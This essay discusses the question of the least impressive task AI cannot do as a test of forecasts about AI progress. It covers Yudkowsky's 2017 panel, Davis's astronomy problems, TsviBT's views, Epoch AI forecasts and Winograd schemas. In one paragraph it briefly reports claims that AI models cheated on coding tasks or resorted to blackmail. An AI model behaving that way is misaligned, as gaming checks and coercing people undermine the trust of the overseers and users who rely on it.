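# Asking for the least impressive task AI cannot do, as a test of AI capability

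## The question and what it is meant to expose

The least-impressive-task question is a request for someone who doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing fast to name the easiest-seeming task they are confident AI will not do by a stated date, or ever. Its purpose is to turn a general doubt into a prediction that can be proved wrong. Someone can keep saying that human-level AI is a long way off despite almost any news, but a single robot could disprove the prediction that no robot will unload a dishwasher within two years.

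The best-known case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. In his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recalls a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most of them agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was very far off, while two kept quiet. AGI here means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. During the question period, Yudkowsky asked the panel for "the least impressive accomplishment that you are very confident cannot be done" within two years.

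Nobody spoke at first, and then two panellists replied, more tentatively than they had spoken about the coming decades. One named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. The best systems then got 50 to 60% of these right, and the panellist felt quite confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years "regardless of the techniques people use". The prediction held for those two years but failed soon afterwards.

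Yudkowsky does not name the conference. It was most likely the Asilomar meeting of January 2017, whose programme Conn (2017) published in *Beneficial AI 2017*. The programme lists Yudkowsky as a participant and includes a panel on human-level AI with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Oren Etzioni. Yudkowsky also writes in his essay that Hassabis was present. This identification is an inference, and the story of the silence comes from Yudkowsky, who has a side in the dispute.

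### A task, a level of confidence and a date

The task named in an answer can be practical work, such as washing the dishes, or a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them. In both cases the dispute is about a capability, meaning what an AI system is able to do, and a system's performance on one occasion is only evidence of that. The 2017 panellists were talking about the whole field of AI, but more recently the question has usually concerned large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to answer questions and take actions.

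The level of confidence is the part speakers most often leave vague. "Very confident" can mean 90% to one person, who expects to be wrong about one such answer in ten, and 99% to another, who expects to be wrong about one in a hundred. Yudkowsky asked the panel what they were very confident about, but later in the essay he describes the question as one about what their picture of the field "definitely prohibited", which is a stronger standard.

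"Not within two years" is a claim about the pace of a field, while "never" is a claim about its limits. The two-year prediction requires an estimate of how much researchers will get done in that time, and it turns out right or wrong when the two years are up. People who say "never" usually have a reason of principle, for instance that a machine which only manipulates symbols cannot understand them, and that reason does not depend on the speed of research. One success refutes "never", but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Someone who believes "never" must also believe "not within two years", so the dated question should be easy for them. But someone can believe "not within two years" without believing "never", and a two-year prediction that comes true lends almost no support to "never".

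Yudkowsky asked for the "least" impressive task because he wanted the lowest point on the scale at which the speaker was still confident. If a panellist had replied that AI would not run a hospital unaided by 2019, nobody would have objected or learned anything. Suppose that "very confident" means 95%, and let *p*(*x*) be the speaker's probability that AI does task *x* by the date. The right answer is then the least impressive *x* for which *p*(*x*) is at most 0.05. Two people who both say that AGI is decades away may still give different answers, one naming the dishes and the other a prize-winning novel. The one who names the dishes has ruled out far more and can more easily turn out wrong.

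The philosopher Karl Popper's work on falsifiability gives a reason to take more interest in the first speaker. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and Popper held that agreement with the facts counts for little unless the claim ran a real risk of being contradicted. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that the sun should bend passing starlight by a definite amount. The astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount. Popper thought that a theory's content lies in what it rules out. "AI will disappoint" rules out hardly anything, whereas "No system will pass 80% on this test before this day" rules out every score above 80% before that day.

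A speaker can, without noticing, replace a prediction with one that is much harder to refute. "AI will not unload a dishwasher by 2019" is a fixed-task prediction, a claim that AI will fail at one named task, and a single fair success refutes it. "There will still be simple things that AI gets wrong" is a some-task prediction, which leaves the task open. It may well be true, and it may matter a good deal to anyone who relies on the system, but refuting it would require showing success at every simple task anybody could think of. In conversation, speakers tend to switch from the first kind of prediction to the second just after the first has failed.

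### If ten years, why not two?

Yudkowsky wanted to show that the panel's confidence had no particular basis. He argues that a person who is sure AGI will not arrive in ten years is claiming to know the limits of what a fast-moving field can do with another 120 months of research papers. Far less can happen in 24 months, so the same knowledge should give that person many examples of less impressive things that AI will not be able to do in two years, "queued up and ready to go". Because the panellists had no such examples ready, Yudkowsky concludes that their long-range confidence did not come from a model of progress in machine learning. He says the same of most talk that AGI is near.

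Anything AI cannot do within ten years it certainly cannot do within two, so the panellists did know one thing that would not happen by 2019, namely AGI. But that is about the most impressive answer available, and the question was about the least impressive. To get from AGI to a task like the dishes, the argument depends on a further premise, that confidence about AGI must rest on a view of which abilities will come before it, in what order and how fast.

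Yudkowsky first supports his suspicion that no such view existed with historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi, by Yudkowsky's account, was 90% sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These are hand-picked failures, and Yudkowsky grants that other people said "decades" and were right. He argues that the two situations feel the same to the expert, who says "fifty years" because they cannot see how to do something, and that this feeling is a poor guide to how long it will take.

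The second piece of evidence is a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. One group estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast reached even odds only after about 120 years. Another group was asked the same about every *task*, and its forecast reached even odds after 44 years. People who were using a model of the field to answer should not have put two such similar events more than seventy years apart. Yudkowsky blames the social pressure to sound sober. A reader who commented on the essay found another cause, which a second reader confirmed. The first group had just given dates for four particular occupations, and then for one they expected to be automated especially late, so consistency pushed their date for all occupations later still.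 This makes the social-pressure explanation much weaker, but it doesn't suggest that the researchers considered their numbers any more carefully.

The most direct reply to the two-year argument denies its premise, because the end of a process can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Yudkowsky relies on this himself, so he can hardly object to it in general. His 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. A weaker player cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about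 nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls, and they count the date as a hard call.

This gives the panellists only limited help, because the Stockfish and Szilard examples involve knowing that something will happen without knowing when, and the panel's claim was about when. "AGI is decades off" is a hard prediction for the same reason. Szilard could no more have promised that there would be no bomb before 1959 than he could have announced one for 1945. A 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast on forecasting AI discussed the difference between predicting a solar eclipse and predicting the weather. Astronomers can date an eclipse decades ahead because they know the mechanism, and that knowledge also lets them answer short-range questions, such as where the moon will be on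 Thursday.

The panellists needed a reason to expect delay that did not depend on the details of the next two years. One reader of the essay, who worked on applications of machine learning and thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did, gave a good one. The reader expected AGI to require new theoretical ideas, something more like building models of the world than the pattern recognition of 2017's neural networks. The reader could not say how long those ideas would take, and admitted to having given inconsistent dates when pressed, but was confident that nobody would reach AGI in five to ten years using only concepts already published. Someone who holds this view can watch AI master one task after another without alarm, because each success shows that the task did not need the missing ideas.

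That position is coherent, and someone who holds it can be confident about the next ten years without having a long list of things AI will be unable to do in two. But they should still have a short list. If ordinary human thinking relies on the missing idea, then some tasks depend on it, and its advocate should be able to say which. The least impressive of those tasks is the answer to Yudkowsky's question. If an advocate cannot name any, no one can test the theory until AGI either arrives or does not.

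The wording of the question is also a little unfair to people who do have a model. A physicist who knows that an atom has a half-life of one minute is practically certain that it will have decayed an hour from now. The physicist can't rule out decay or survival over the next ten seconds, but can put the chance of decay at roughly 11%. A researcher may be in the same position about the next two years of AI, able to give sensible odds of 30% for one task and 15% for another, but near-certain about very few tasks short of AGI. Asking for the odds that a robot unloads a dishwasher by 2019 would have let such a researcher show some knowledge, while asking for things that certainly *cannot* happen mostly does not. Someone confident about the next ten years should therefore have odds for the next two. Yudkowsky asked for more than such odds, but the panel had not offered even those before he asked.

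Critics have since made the same demand of Yudkowsky. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the theory in his book with Soares makes no testable predictions about AI systems that come before the superhuman ones it warns of. They ask for these weaker, earlier consequences, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. Without such predictions, they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable". (They have an interest too, since the essay first appeared on the website of their company, Mechanize, and opens by remarking that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.) Yudkowsky and Soares do list present-day behaviour that they say fits their theory, such as models that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this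 behaviour looks human, whereas the theory leads one to expect something alien, and that Yudkowsky and Soares explain the data after the fact.

Yudkowsky has a partial defence. He claims that disaster will follow if someone builds such a system, but not when, so he doesn't need to give a timetable, whereas the panellists had volunteered one. But his claim is also about how present training methods shape the motives of the systems they produce, and developers use those methods every day. A theory about that should yield definite predictions about today's systems, for the same reason that a theory of AGI's remoteness should yield definite predictions about 2019.

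### What a silence can show

The other line of reply, which doesn't dispute the logic, is that the question was hard to answer on the spot. To answer well, a panellist had to search through all the tasks they could think of, keep those with a sufficiently low chance of success, and pick the least impressive, while also guessing what Yudkowsky meant by "impressive" and "very confident". That takes time even for someone with an excellent model of the field, and nobody on the stage had any reason to have done it beforehand.

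Speakers also had more to lose from a wrong answer, which people would remember, than to gain from a correct one, which would get little credit because two years later somebody would point to an even less impressive task that AI had also failed to do. If the setting was Asilomar, the organisers were posting recordings with the speakers' approval and, as Conn wrote at the time, expected to post almost everything. Naming a task could also make it more likely to be done. Yudkowsky remarks that with Hassabis present, everyone knew that DeepMind might go and do whatever they named if it was not impossible enough. Under those conditions a thoughtful person hesitates and then speaks tentatively, as somebody who takes the difference between 90% and 99% seriously should.

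The silence by itself is weak evidence that the panellists had no model of the field, because many people with a model would have fallen silent too. Yudkowsky thinks they used the pause to start modelling the field in earnest, and he gives them credit for seeing how hard that was. His complaint is about what they had said before the pause, and the change of tone is better evidence for it. If caution before an audience explains why they were tentative about predictions two years out, it should also have made them tentative about predictions thirty years out. It did not, presumably because nobody comes back after thirty years to check. This partly concedes Yudkowsky's point, since the same incentives that excuse the silence also explain why the panellists said "decades away" so easily.

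The test would be fairer if people could answer privately. One reader suggested that the periodic surveys of machine-learning researchers ask what they are confident will *not* be achieved within a given number of years, so that somebody could check the answers later. If respondents were anonymous and had a week to think, those who had merely been reluctant would answer, and a blank would be some evidence that the respondent could not name such a task.

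### The mirror question

Optimists can be just as vague, and in 2022 a forum user devised a question for them. The thread, *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, concerned an LLM that OpenAI had not yet released. It was based on a companion thread about the least impressive thing that GPT-4 would be unable to do. Participants were to name the most impressive thing that they gave GPT-4 about a 5% chance of being able to do. They were to make the task harder if their probability was too high and easier if it was too low. Probabilities between 1% and 10% were acceptable.

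The author also defined "impressive", which Yudkowsky had left undefined, as economically useful, as good as a human expert, or startlingly creative. The author distinguished this from "surprising", noting that it would be surprising if GPT-4 reversed a long text, because LLMs were bad at that sort of thing, but nobody would be impressed.

Some replies were much bolder than others. One person named a grandmaster rating on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, but four months later was 95% sure that no model would reach it in 2023. Another named the best machine translation in every language, without special training in translation. A third looked beyond GPT-4 and expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, within five years. Someone with a background in mathematics replied that this would be truly shocking even within ten years, and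 guessed that dominating humanity would be easier for an AI.

Both questions rely on a ranking of tasks like the one in that reply. If AI's chance of success fell steadily as tasks became more impressive, the two questions would have the same answer, because the least impressive task with at most a 5% chance would also be the most impressive task with at least a 5% chance. In practice, people's answers to the two are far apart. The same person can doubt that an LLM will reverse a paragraph and give it a fair chance of tutoring undergraduates. The distance between the answers roughly measures how uneven that person expects AI's abilities to be.

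The mirror question puts the optimist at less risk than the original puts the skeptic. When a task given a 5% chance does not happen, the optimist loses no credibility, since that was the expected result nineteen times in twenty. A skeptic who was 95% confident that AI would fail loses substantial credibility if it succeeds. An optimist's 5% estimates can be shown to be wrong only as a batch, if none of a hundred comes true or if thirty do. Putting both sides at equal risk would require asking the optimist for the most impressive thing they are very confident AI *will* do by the date.

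One participant in the thread came close to this unprompted by making predictions at several levels of ability. They gave a 50% or higher chance that GPT-4 would be accurate enough to help people teach themselves new skills, and a 10 to 20% chance that it would work as a middling professional tutor in most undergraduate subjects, able to spot a student's particular misunderstandings and choose suitable exercises. Only tutoring at that level combined with useful brainstorming on graduate-level research questions was unlikely enough for the 5% slot. Readers can learn something about the forecaster's judgement from almost any outcome when the predictions are spread out like this.

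## How the task is chosen

Anyone can list tasks that today's AI gets wrong, but the list doesn't show which failures will last. To pick a lasting one, a skeptic needs a theory of what AI lacks and a task that no system could do without the missing ability. If AI does the task anyway, the skeptic learns that something in the theory was wrong. The ARC puzzles, which are easy for people and were long hard for machines, came from such a theory. So did the answers of three skeptics who have explained their reasons in writing.

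### Eclipses

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was choosing tasks this way before LLMs existed. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2012) argued that AI was far below human ability at basic tasks such as vision and understanding language, and that reasoning about the real world was especially hard. He concluded that superhuman general intelligence was not imminent. He posed three astronomy problems: whether a solar eclipse can ever come the day after a lunar one, whether the sun or Sirius looks brighter from near Polaris, and when the sun will next rise over Aristarchus.

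These questions require little knowledge of astronomy. A lunar eclipse happens at full moon and a solar eclipse at new moon, about two weeks apart, so the answer to the eclipse question is no. The sun and Sirius are close together compared with their distance from Polaris, so Sirius, which gives off more light, looks brighter from there. Aristarchus is a crater on the moon, where a day lasts about a month. The facts are in any encyclopedia, but answering the questions also requires picturing where the bodies are.

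Davis returned to the problems in a later note, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known LLM. He conceded that one of the paper's claims, that software for vision and language levels off well below human ability, had aged badly. But he gave the astronomy problems "some more years or decades of life". He also considered how an LLM might get the eclipse question right without any picture of the sky. It might match the question to a sentence somebody had written saying that solar and lunar eclipses are never less than about 14 days apart.

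He thought this unlikely for two reasons. Probably nobody had written such a sentence. And to get from "never less than 14 days apart" to a "no" on whether they are ever one day apart, a model has to deal with a quantifier, a negation and a yes-or-no question, all of which LLMs handled very badly. Even a lucky match would not help with similar questions that nobody had bothered to write about, such as whether the sun is ever directly overhead two hours after sunrise. (It moves across the sky at about 15 degrees an hour, so it needs some six hours to get there.)

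Davis had considered how AI could succeed without the missing ability, and he had new questions ready to detect this. His weakest point was his remark about negation, which described the LLMs of the time and did not follow from his theory. The timeframe "years or decades" is also too vague to test.

He later tested models on related problems. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tried GPT-4 on 105 original science and maths problems. The model could use either Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service, or Code Interpreter, which runs code the model writes. Eight of the problems asked what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse, and each had eight possible answers. GPT-4 got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter, compared with an average of one from guessing.

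In transcripts published with comments in *“Calculation-Free” Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023), GPT-4 was asked what an astronaut on the near side of the moon sees during a lunar eclipse. It chose the sunlit earth with a small shadow crossing it for the view towards the earth, but correctly chose the dark earth blocking the sun for the view towards the sun. The earth and the sun are in the same direction during a lunar eclipse, so nobody picturing the scene could give both answers. Yet GPT-4 also worked out that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones has a probability of about 0.289 of being invertible in arithmetic modulo 2, which few people could do.

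A year later, Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same 105 problems to one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. It got 90 right. It answered all four questions about the near side of the moon correctly, but gave the same four answers for the far side, where the moon blocks the view of the earth. Davis compared the model to a strong maths or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator, and found that spatial reasoning was still its weak point.

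One group of problems shows how AI can solve a task without using the ability the task was meant to test. Davis had asked whether three cities, such as Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, run clockwise or anticlockwise, expecting a solver to need to imagine a map. The 2024 model instead looked up the latitudes and longitudes and put them into the shoelace formula, which computes a polygon's area from its corners, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the direction of travel. That refutes any prediction that AI could not answer the question, but it is poor evidence that the model can imagine a map. Because Davis knew what the original question was meant to test, he was able to suggest follow-up questions that the formula does not help with, such as which way the pen goes round when someone draws the loop of a 6.

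### A language course and an odd-shaped object

In a 2025 forum discussion about ways AI might end in disaster, someone asked a skeptical commenter for the easiest thing that LLMs would still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and at the end of 2030. The commenter is probably the writer Benjamin Ross Hoffman, though the only evidence is that the commenter answered the 2026 part with a link to an essay on Hoffman's website.

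The commenter starts from the theory that LLMs are surprisingly useful largely because a lot of knowledge work never needed real thought. The commenter also argues that LLMs are far less inventive than Einstein or the hunter-gatherers who first took up farming.

The linked essay, *LLMs for language learning*, derives a task from a narrower version of this. Programmers have long been able to search and rearrange text by its spelling. If LLMs can do the same by meaning, the essay argues, it should be fairly easy to build a language course that beats the best audio courses. The course would introduce words in a sensible order and keep reusing them in sentences that people might say. An LLM would supply the material on request, for example twenty sentences that use only grammar and vocabulary the learner already knows, each containing at least one word that needs practice. If the learner paused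 over an answer or took a week off, the course would bring the difficult words back sooner. The author thought nobody could yet build a good version without a huge amount of expert work.

A reader of *LLMs for language learning* replied that the obstacle was drudgery. Somebody has to write a very detailed curriculum and keep a running record of what each learner knows, which is a lot of work but not technically difficult. If this is right, the app could be missing in 2026 because nobody had paid for it, so its absence would be weak evidence about what LLMs can do. Another reader was already learning Macedonian with two chatbots. The chatbots adjusted well to the reader's level within a conversation, but the reader had found no good way to carry a record of strengths and weaknesses over to the next one. The commenter's prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because the commenter allowed for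 workarounds "that involve lowered standards" without defining the standard.

The commenter expects that in 2030 LLMs will still frequently fail at word problems that need simple geometric reasoning about an object with several parts, if it is not the sort of object that usually appears in word problems. This is close to Davis's theory, and it is a better choice than the app because anyone can test it by inventing an odd object and asking about it, without a product having to be built first. The commenter also makes two much less modest predictions for 2030, that LLMs will be unable to write consistently in Elizabethan English without anachronisms, or to forge a Dead Sea Scroll with mostly new, user-specified content well enough to fool good textual critics. The commenter admits that these may not be the easiest examples, since hardly anyone could do either, but LLMs should do much worse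 on them than their general fluency suggests.

### Abilities that are hard to turn into tasks

TsviBT, who writes about AI, has a theory that makes the question hard to answer. In 2023 a reader asked him to name something specific that LLMs would not do soon, and that would make him expect AGI much earlier if one did it within three years. He found the demand for specifics frustrating, but replied that LLMs would not understand things deeply. By deep understanding he meant finding new instances of an idea, revising the idea in light of new claims about it, and seeing what new evidence implies for it. He added that somebody would now show him an LLM making an analogy, and that he would not care, because he regards analogies as only an outward sign of such understanding.

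The reader suggested more concrete versions, including an LLM that solves a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people find useful. TsviBT objected that a short program could print endless definitions by filling in the blanks in "a space where every subset with property *P* also has property *Q*", and that a few of them would probably be new and useful. He would be impressed if an LLM had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

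Another suggestion was to teach an LLM a concept missing from its training data. TsviBT expected LLMs to manage this for a concept like "red and smaller than a microwave", but not for angular momentum, the physicist's measure of rotational motion. He proposed training a model on text with every trace of angular momentum removed, then testing whether it could learn the idea from examples. When another reader later predicted that a reasoning model would succeed, TsviBT said he would not be very surprised, and called his own example confused. Physicists had worked out angular momentum in detail long before mathematicians defined the cross product, which textbooks now use to write it down, so it is unclear whether the experimenter should remove the cross product too. A big concept is so spread out through other ideas that nobody can say exactly what removing it would involve.

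By October 2025, TsviBT's usual answer to the least-impressive-task question was that AI will not "make lots of original interesting math concepts". People complained that this is among the most impressive things anyone does. He agrees that there are many easier things AI will be unable to do for decades, where "easier" means that far more people can do them. Examples include picking up small knacks, noticing an unexpected connection, and finding a way of looking at a confusing situation that makes sense of it.

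TsviBT doesn't give these as answers because they are not well-defined kinds of task. "AI can't learn knacks" is false, since AI has learned plenty of them. He thinks AI lacks the ability to keep producing new ones wherever they are needed, which he says children do constantly. To test for this ability, somebody has to pick a particular knack, describe it, collect examples and decide what counts as success. But if a task is fairly easy and routine, with clear feedback and many demonstrations, he expects AI to do it soon. Specifying the task therefore tends to turn it into one that AI can learn. Mathematics is a partial exception because mathematicians are supposed to turn vague ideas into explicit definitions, so other mathematicians can see when somebody has failed to produce any.

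If TsviBT is right, a skeptic can justifiably make a some-task prediction while having almost no fixed-task predictions. The obvious objection is that this makes the view very hard to refute. One reader told him that "interesting" seemed to be his own private standard, that LLMs are already creative in most ordinary senses of the word, and that by the time AI can write mathematics papers of a given quality, the standard for what is interesting will have risen. TsviBT replied that the difficulty of wording the claim so that someone can check it was part of his point. He thinks this is less difficult in mathematics, and he is content to disagree with anyone who doesn't see what he means by creativity.

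That reply doesn't answer most of the objection, because no number of checkable successes could count against a theory that treats them all as unimportant. But in the earlier discussion, TsviBT had roughly agreed with a firmer prediction. A reader took his argument to imply that, over the next three years, no LLM would produce a new and useful concept that got substantial adoption in an existing field, for instance by more than 10% of the people working in it. TsviBT made an exception for marginal cases in which an LLM had merely helped. He would think AGI much closer if a model produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needed them. This is difficult to measure, but the people in the field would notice if it happened.

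### New concepts and new proofs

Readers have offered TsviBT a counterexample dating back to GPT-3, which reportedly invented the "*n*-cohesive ring". A ring is a system of numbers, or similar objects, that can be added and multiplied. It is *n*-cohesive if, for every prime *p* that divides its characteristic (the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0), *p*ⁿ divides the number of elements that have a multiplicative inverse. For example, arithmetic modulo 8 has characteristic 8, whose only prime factor is 2. Four elements have inverses (1, 3, 5 and 7), and 2² divides 4, so the ring is 2-cohesive.

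The mathematician who publicised the definition found it somewhat interesting. Another participant thought it was probably a fluke if nobody had a better example almost three years later. Someone else replied that newer models should produce flukes at least as good, and was asked why, then, there was no better example from the previous year. One definition that nobody later used is weak evidence against a prediction about "lots" of them.

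A proof from 2026 is a harder case. An AI system solved problem 1196 in the catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using weights that looked odd and unmotivated at first. The weights come from the von Mangoldt function Λ, which number theorists have used since the nineteenth century. Λ(*q*) is log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(*q*) over all the divisors *q* of a number *n* is log *n*. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 contribute log 2 each and 3 contributes log 3, which makes log 12. This identity restates the fact that every number factors uniquely into primes, and it removed a difficulty that had blocked the usual approach.

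The mathematician Terence Tao took a close interest. He had long suspected that number theorists use probability in an unnecessarily complicated way, and the trick may help simplify the general theory. According to one reader, though, he would call it clever but not original. If so, the system found a new use for an old concept. That refutes anyone who predicted that AI would not solve open problems, but it does not refute TsviBT. If other mathematicians take up the trick and reorganise part of the subject around it, however, they may come to regard it as a concept in its own right. Anyone competent can check a proof as soon as it appears, but mathematicians often need years of using a concept to find out how much it is worth.

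### Why impressiveness is a poor guide

Yudkowsky asks for the *least* impressive task, and people judge how impressive a task is by how hard it is for other people. That ranking is often wrong for machines. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make computers play board games or do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and so feel effortless, whereas people have reasoned abstractly for only a short time and find it hard. Judging by effort also leads people to overestimate what a task requires. A reader of *A bear case*, an essay that predicts slow progress, gives the example of Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence.

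LLMs learn skills in an order that no human does. Shortly before GPT-4's release, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT models had become highly skilled translators between many languages at a smaller size than they needed for fairly simple arithmetic. A likely reason is that the internet holds vast amounts of text in many languages, while few people write out their sums.

In the same post, *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist (2022) describes almost answering the forum question about the least impressive thing that GPT-4 would be unable to do. The answer would have been Morse code, a short table of dots and dashes that a child can learn. No GPT model had managed it, including the newly released ChatGPT, so it seemed as safe a guess as any. But nostalgebraist expected some larger model to learn it eventually and had no reason to think that model would have to be larger than GPT-4.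 The guess would imply nothing about GPT-4 or the person who made it, whether it was right or wrong, so nostalgebraist called the exercise frivolous.

That conclusion is too broad. A prediction about Morse code would have been uninformative because it rested only on the failures of earlier models. If GPT-3 had answered Davis's eclipse questions and all their variants, it would have contradicted a belief that Davis had given reasons for. Instead, nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would not be very useful for at least a year after its commercial release. The prediction rested on a theory that nobody yet knew how to put LLMs to work, but nostalgebraist declined to define it precisely. According to a postscript, OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth, and its forecast and nostalgebraist's could not both come true, which provided a rough check.

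Because the two orders differ, anyone who takes "least impressive" literally will usually pick a quirk. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an essay on possible paths for AI, lists some, such as miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry" or falling for altered versions of a well-known riddle about a surgeon. It notes that the next model may fix any one of these failures while others of the same sort persist. A prediction about "strawberry" is easy to check, but people learn very little when it fails. They need to first use the theory to pick out the whole class of tasks, and then look for its least impressive member.

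### Choosing from one's own work

People who expect rapid progress tend to start from work that somebody needs done. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tried to get AI to do three tasks from their own job. The writer spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, counted a result as a success only if it was good enough to use, and then estimated when AI would reach that standard.

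| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site, but with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but so full of small errors that rewriting it was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
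| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The writer could forecast the website task by extending a trend. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. That length was then about six hours and doubling roughly twice a year, which would make it about a day by December. The writer thought the website would take a person several days, so success by then was possible but unlikely. To move the article, an AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Task lengths for that kind of work were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at about the same rate, so the writer expected fast progress there too. Writing the article was the only task with no clear trend, and the writer admits to relying on "vibes" for it.

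These estimates also show Moravec's paradox. The writer finds writing an article much easier than building the website, but expects it to take AI longer. Moving the article takes two hours of tedious clicking, but one of the AI agents could not copy and paste the text properly.

The article also answers the least-impressive-task question for the end of 2026, by the standard of 95% confidence, and its writer thinks AI may take over their whole job within several years. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster who expects fast progress, has also put odds on what AI will fail to do by a given date. The two groups choose tasks for different purposes. Davis's eclipse tasks have no practical value, but an AI's success on them would count against his theory. If AI moves the article to both websites, that will matter to Epoch AI's staff but won't contradict any theory of what machines lack. It also won't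 put the writer out of work, because these tasks were never meant to be the hardest parts of the job, and the writer expects to move on to whatever AI still does badly.

### Side effects of choosing

To check a prediction, people need a rule that separates success from failure, and AI developers can use the same rule to train a system. The system makes many attempts, a program grades them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works well when code has to pass a test, but badly when an editor has to judge prose. Epoch AI gives this difference as one reason why AI may improve more slowly at writing than at coding. Another reason is that less money is at stake in writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000 and some 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so total pay is roughly nine times as large in software engineering.

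Asking a skeptic for a checkable task pushes the choice towards the tasks on which AI improves fastest. When the skeptic's prediction fails, people can easily read too much into the failure. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 realistic work tasks that take an expert seven hours each on average, was an expensive attempt to measure AI's ability to do real jobs. The tasks were neatly packaged versions of the work, and AI models reached the experts' level on them soon after GDPval came out, yet Epoch AI still described the economic effects as muted in February 2026.

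Skeptics should still be specific, because people may be able to mark a task that software can't. The Epoch AI writer asked whether the result was good enough to use. Mathematicians could read a mix of new definitions by people and by AI, without knowing which were which, and say which they would want to work with. Such judgements are slower and less consistent than a program's, but they let a skeptic name the kind of tasks that TsviBT cares about.

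Naming a task in public also changes how likely AI is to succeed at it, as Yudkowsky remarked about the 2017 panel. A published puzzle can end up in the training data of later models, and developers can fix a well-known failure without fixing its cause. The commenter who predicted that AI would have trouble with odd-shaped objects expects this, and so predicts failure on that kind of problem in general, except for any example that becomes famous.

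The exception is reasonable if the skeptic can keep producing fresh examples, as Davis did. Without them it becomes an excuse, because people can call any solved example famous. Attention also speeds up progress on some tasks more than others. Nobody had put much effort into teaching GPT-3 Morse code, and a few weeks of work might have been enough. If TsviBT is right about what AI lacks, the same effort would make no progress on original mathematics. Skeptics should therefore estimate the chance that AI will do the task once people have heard about it and started trying. The essay on language courses comes close to inviting such attempts, since it says somebody might make a lot of money by changing its author's mind.

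## Sets of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines

One trick can be enough to solve a single task, as the shoelace formula was for Davis's question about three cities. Some researchers have therefore written large sets of tasks that people find easy and that all seem to need the same ability, which the researchers think machines lack. Winograd schemas, which one of the 2017 panellists named, and the ARC puzzles are two such sets whose histories are well documented, from the designers' reasons for making them to when AI did well on them.

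### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test than Alan Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Levesque's best-known schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
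- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure. Readers rely on knowing that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too large or the container is too small, so changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to.

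Testers show a system only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the word that changes between the two sentences, such as "pick the nearest noun", gives the right answer for one and the wrong answer for the other, so it scores 50% on average.

Levesque also wanted to defeat programs that searched the web for each noun together with the changing word and chose the more common combination. He therefore excluded pairs like the one in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could answer correctly without knowing anything about overtaking. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so a count of web pages shouldn't favour either.

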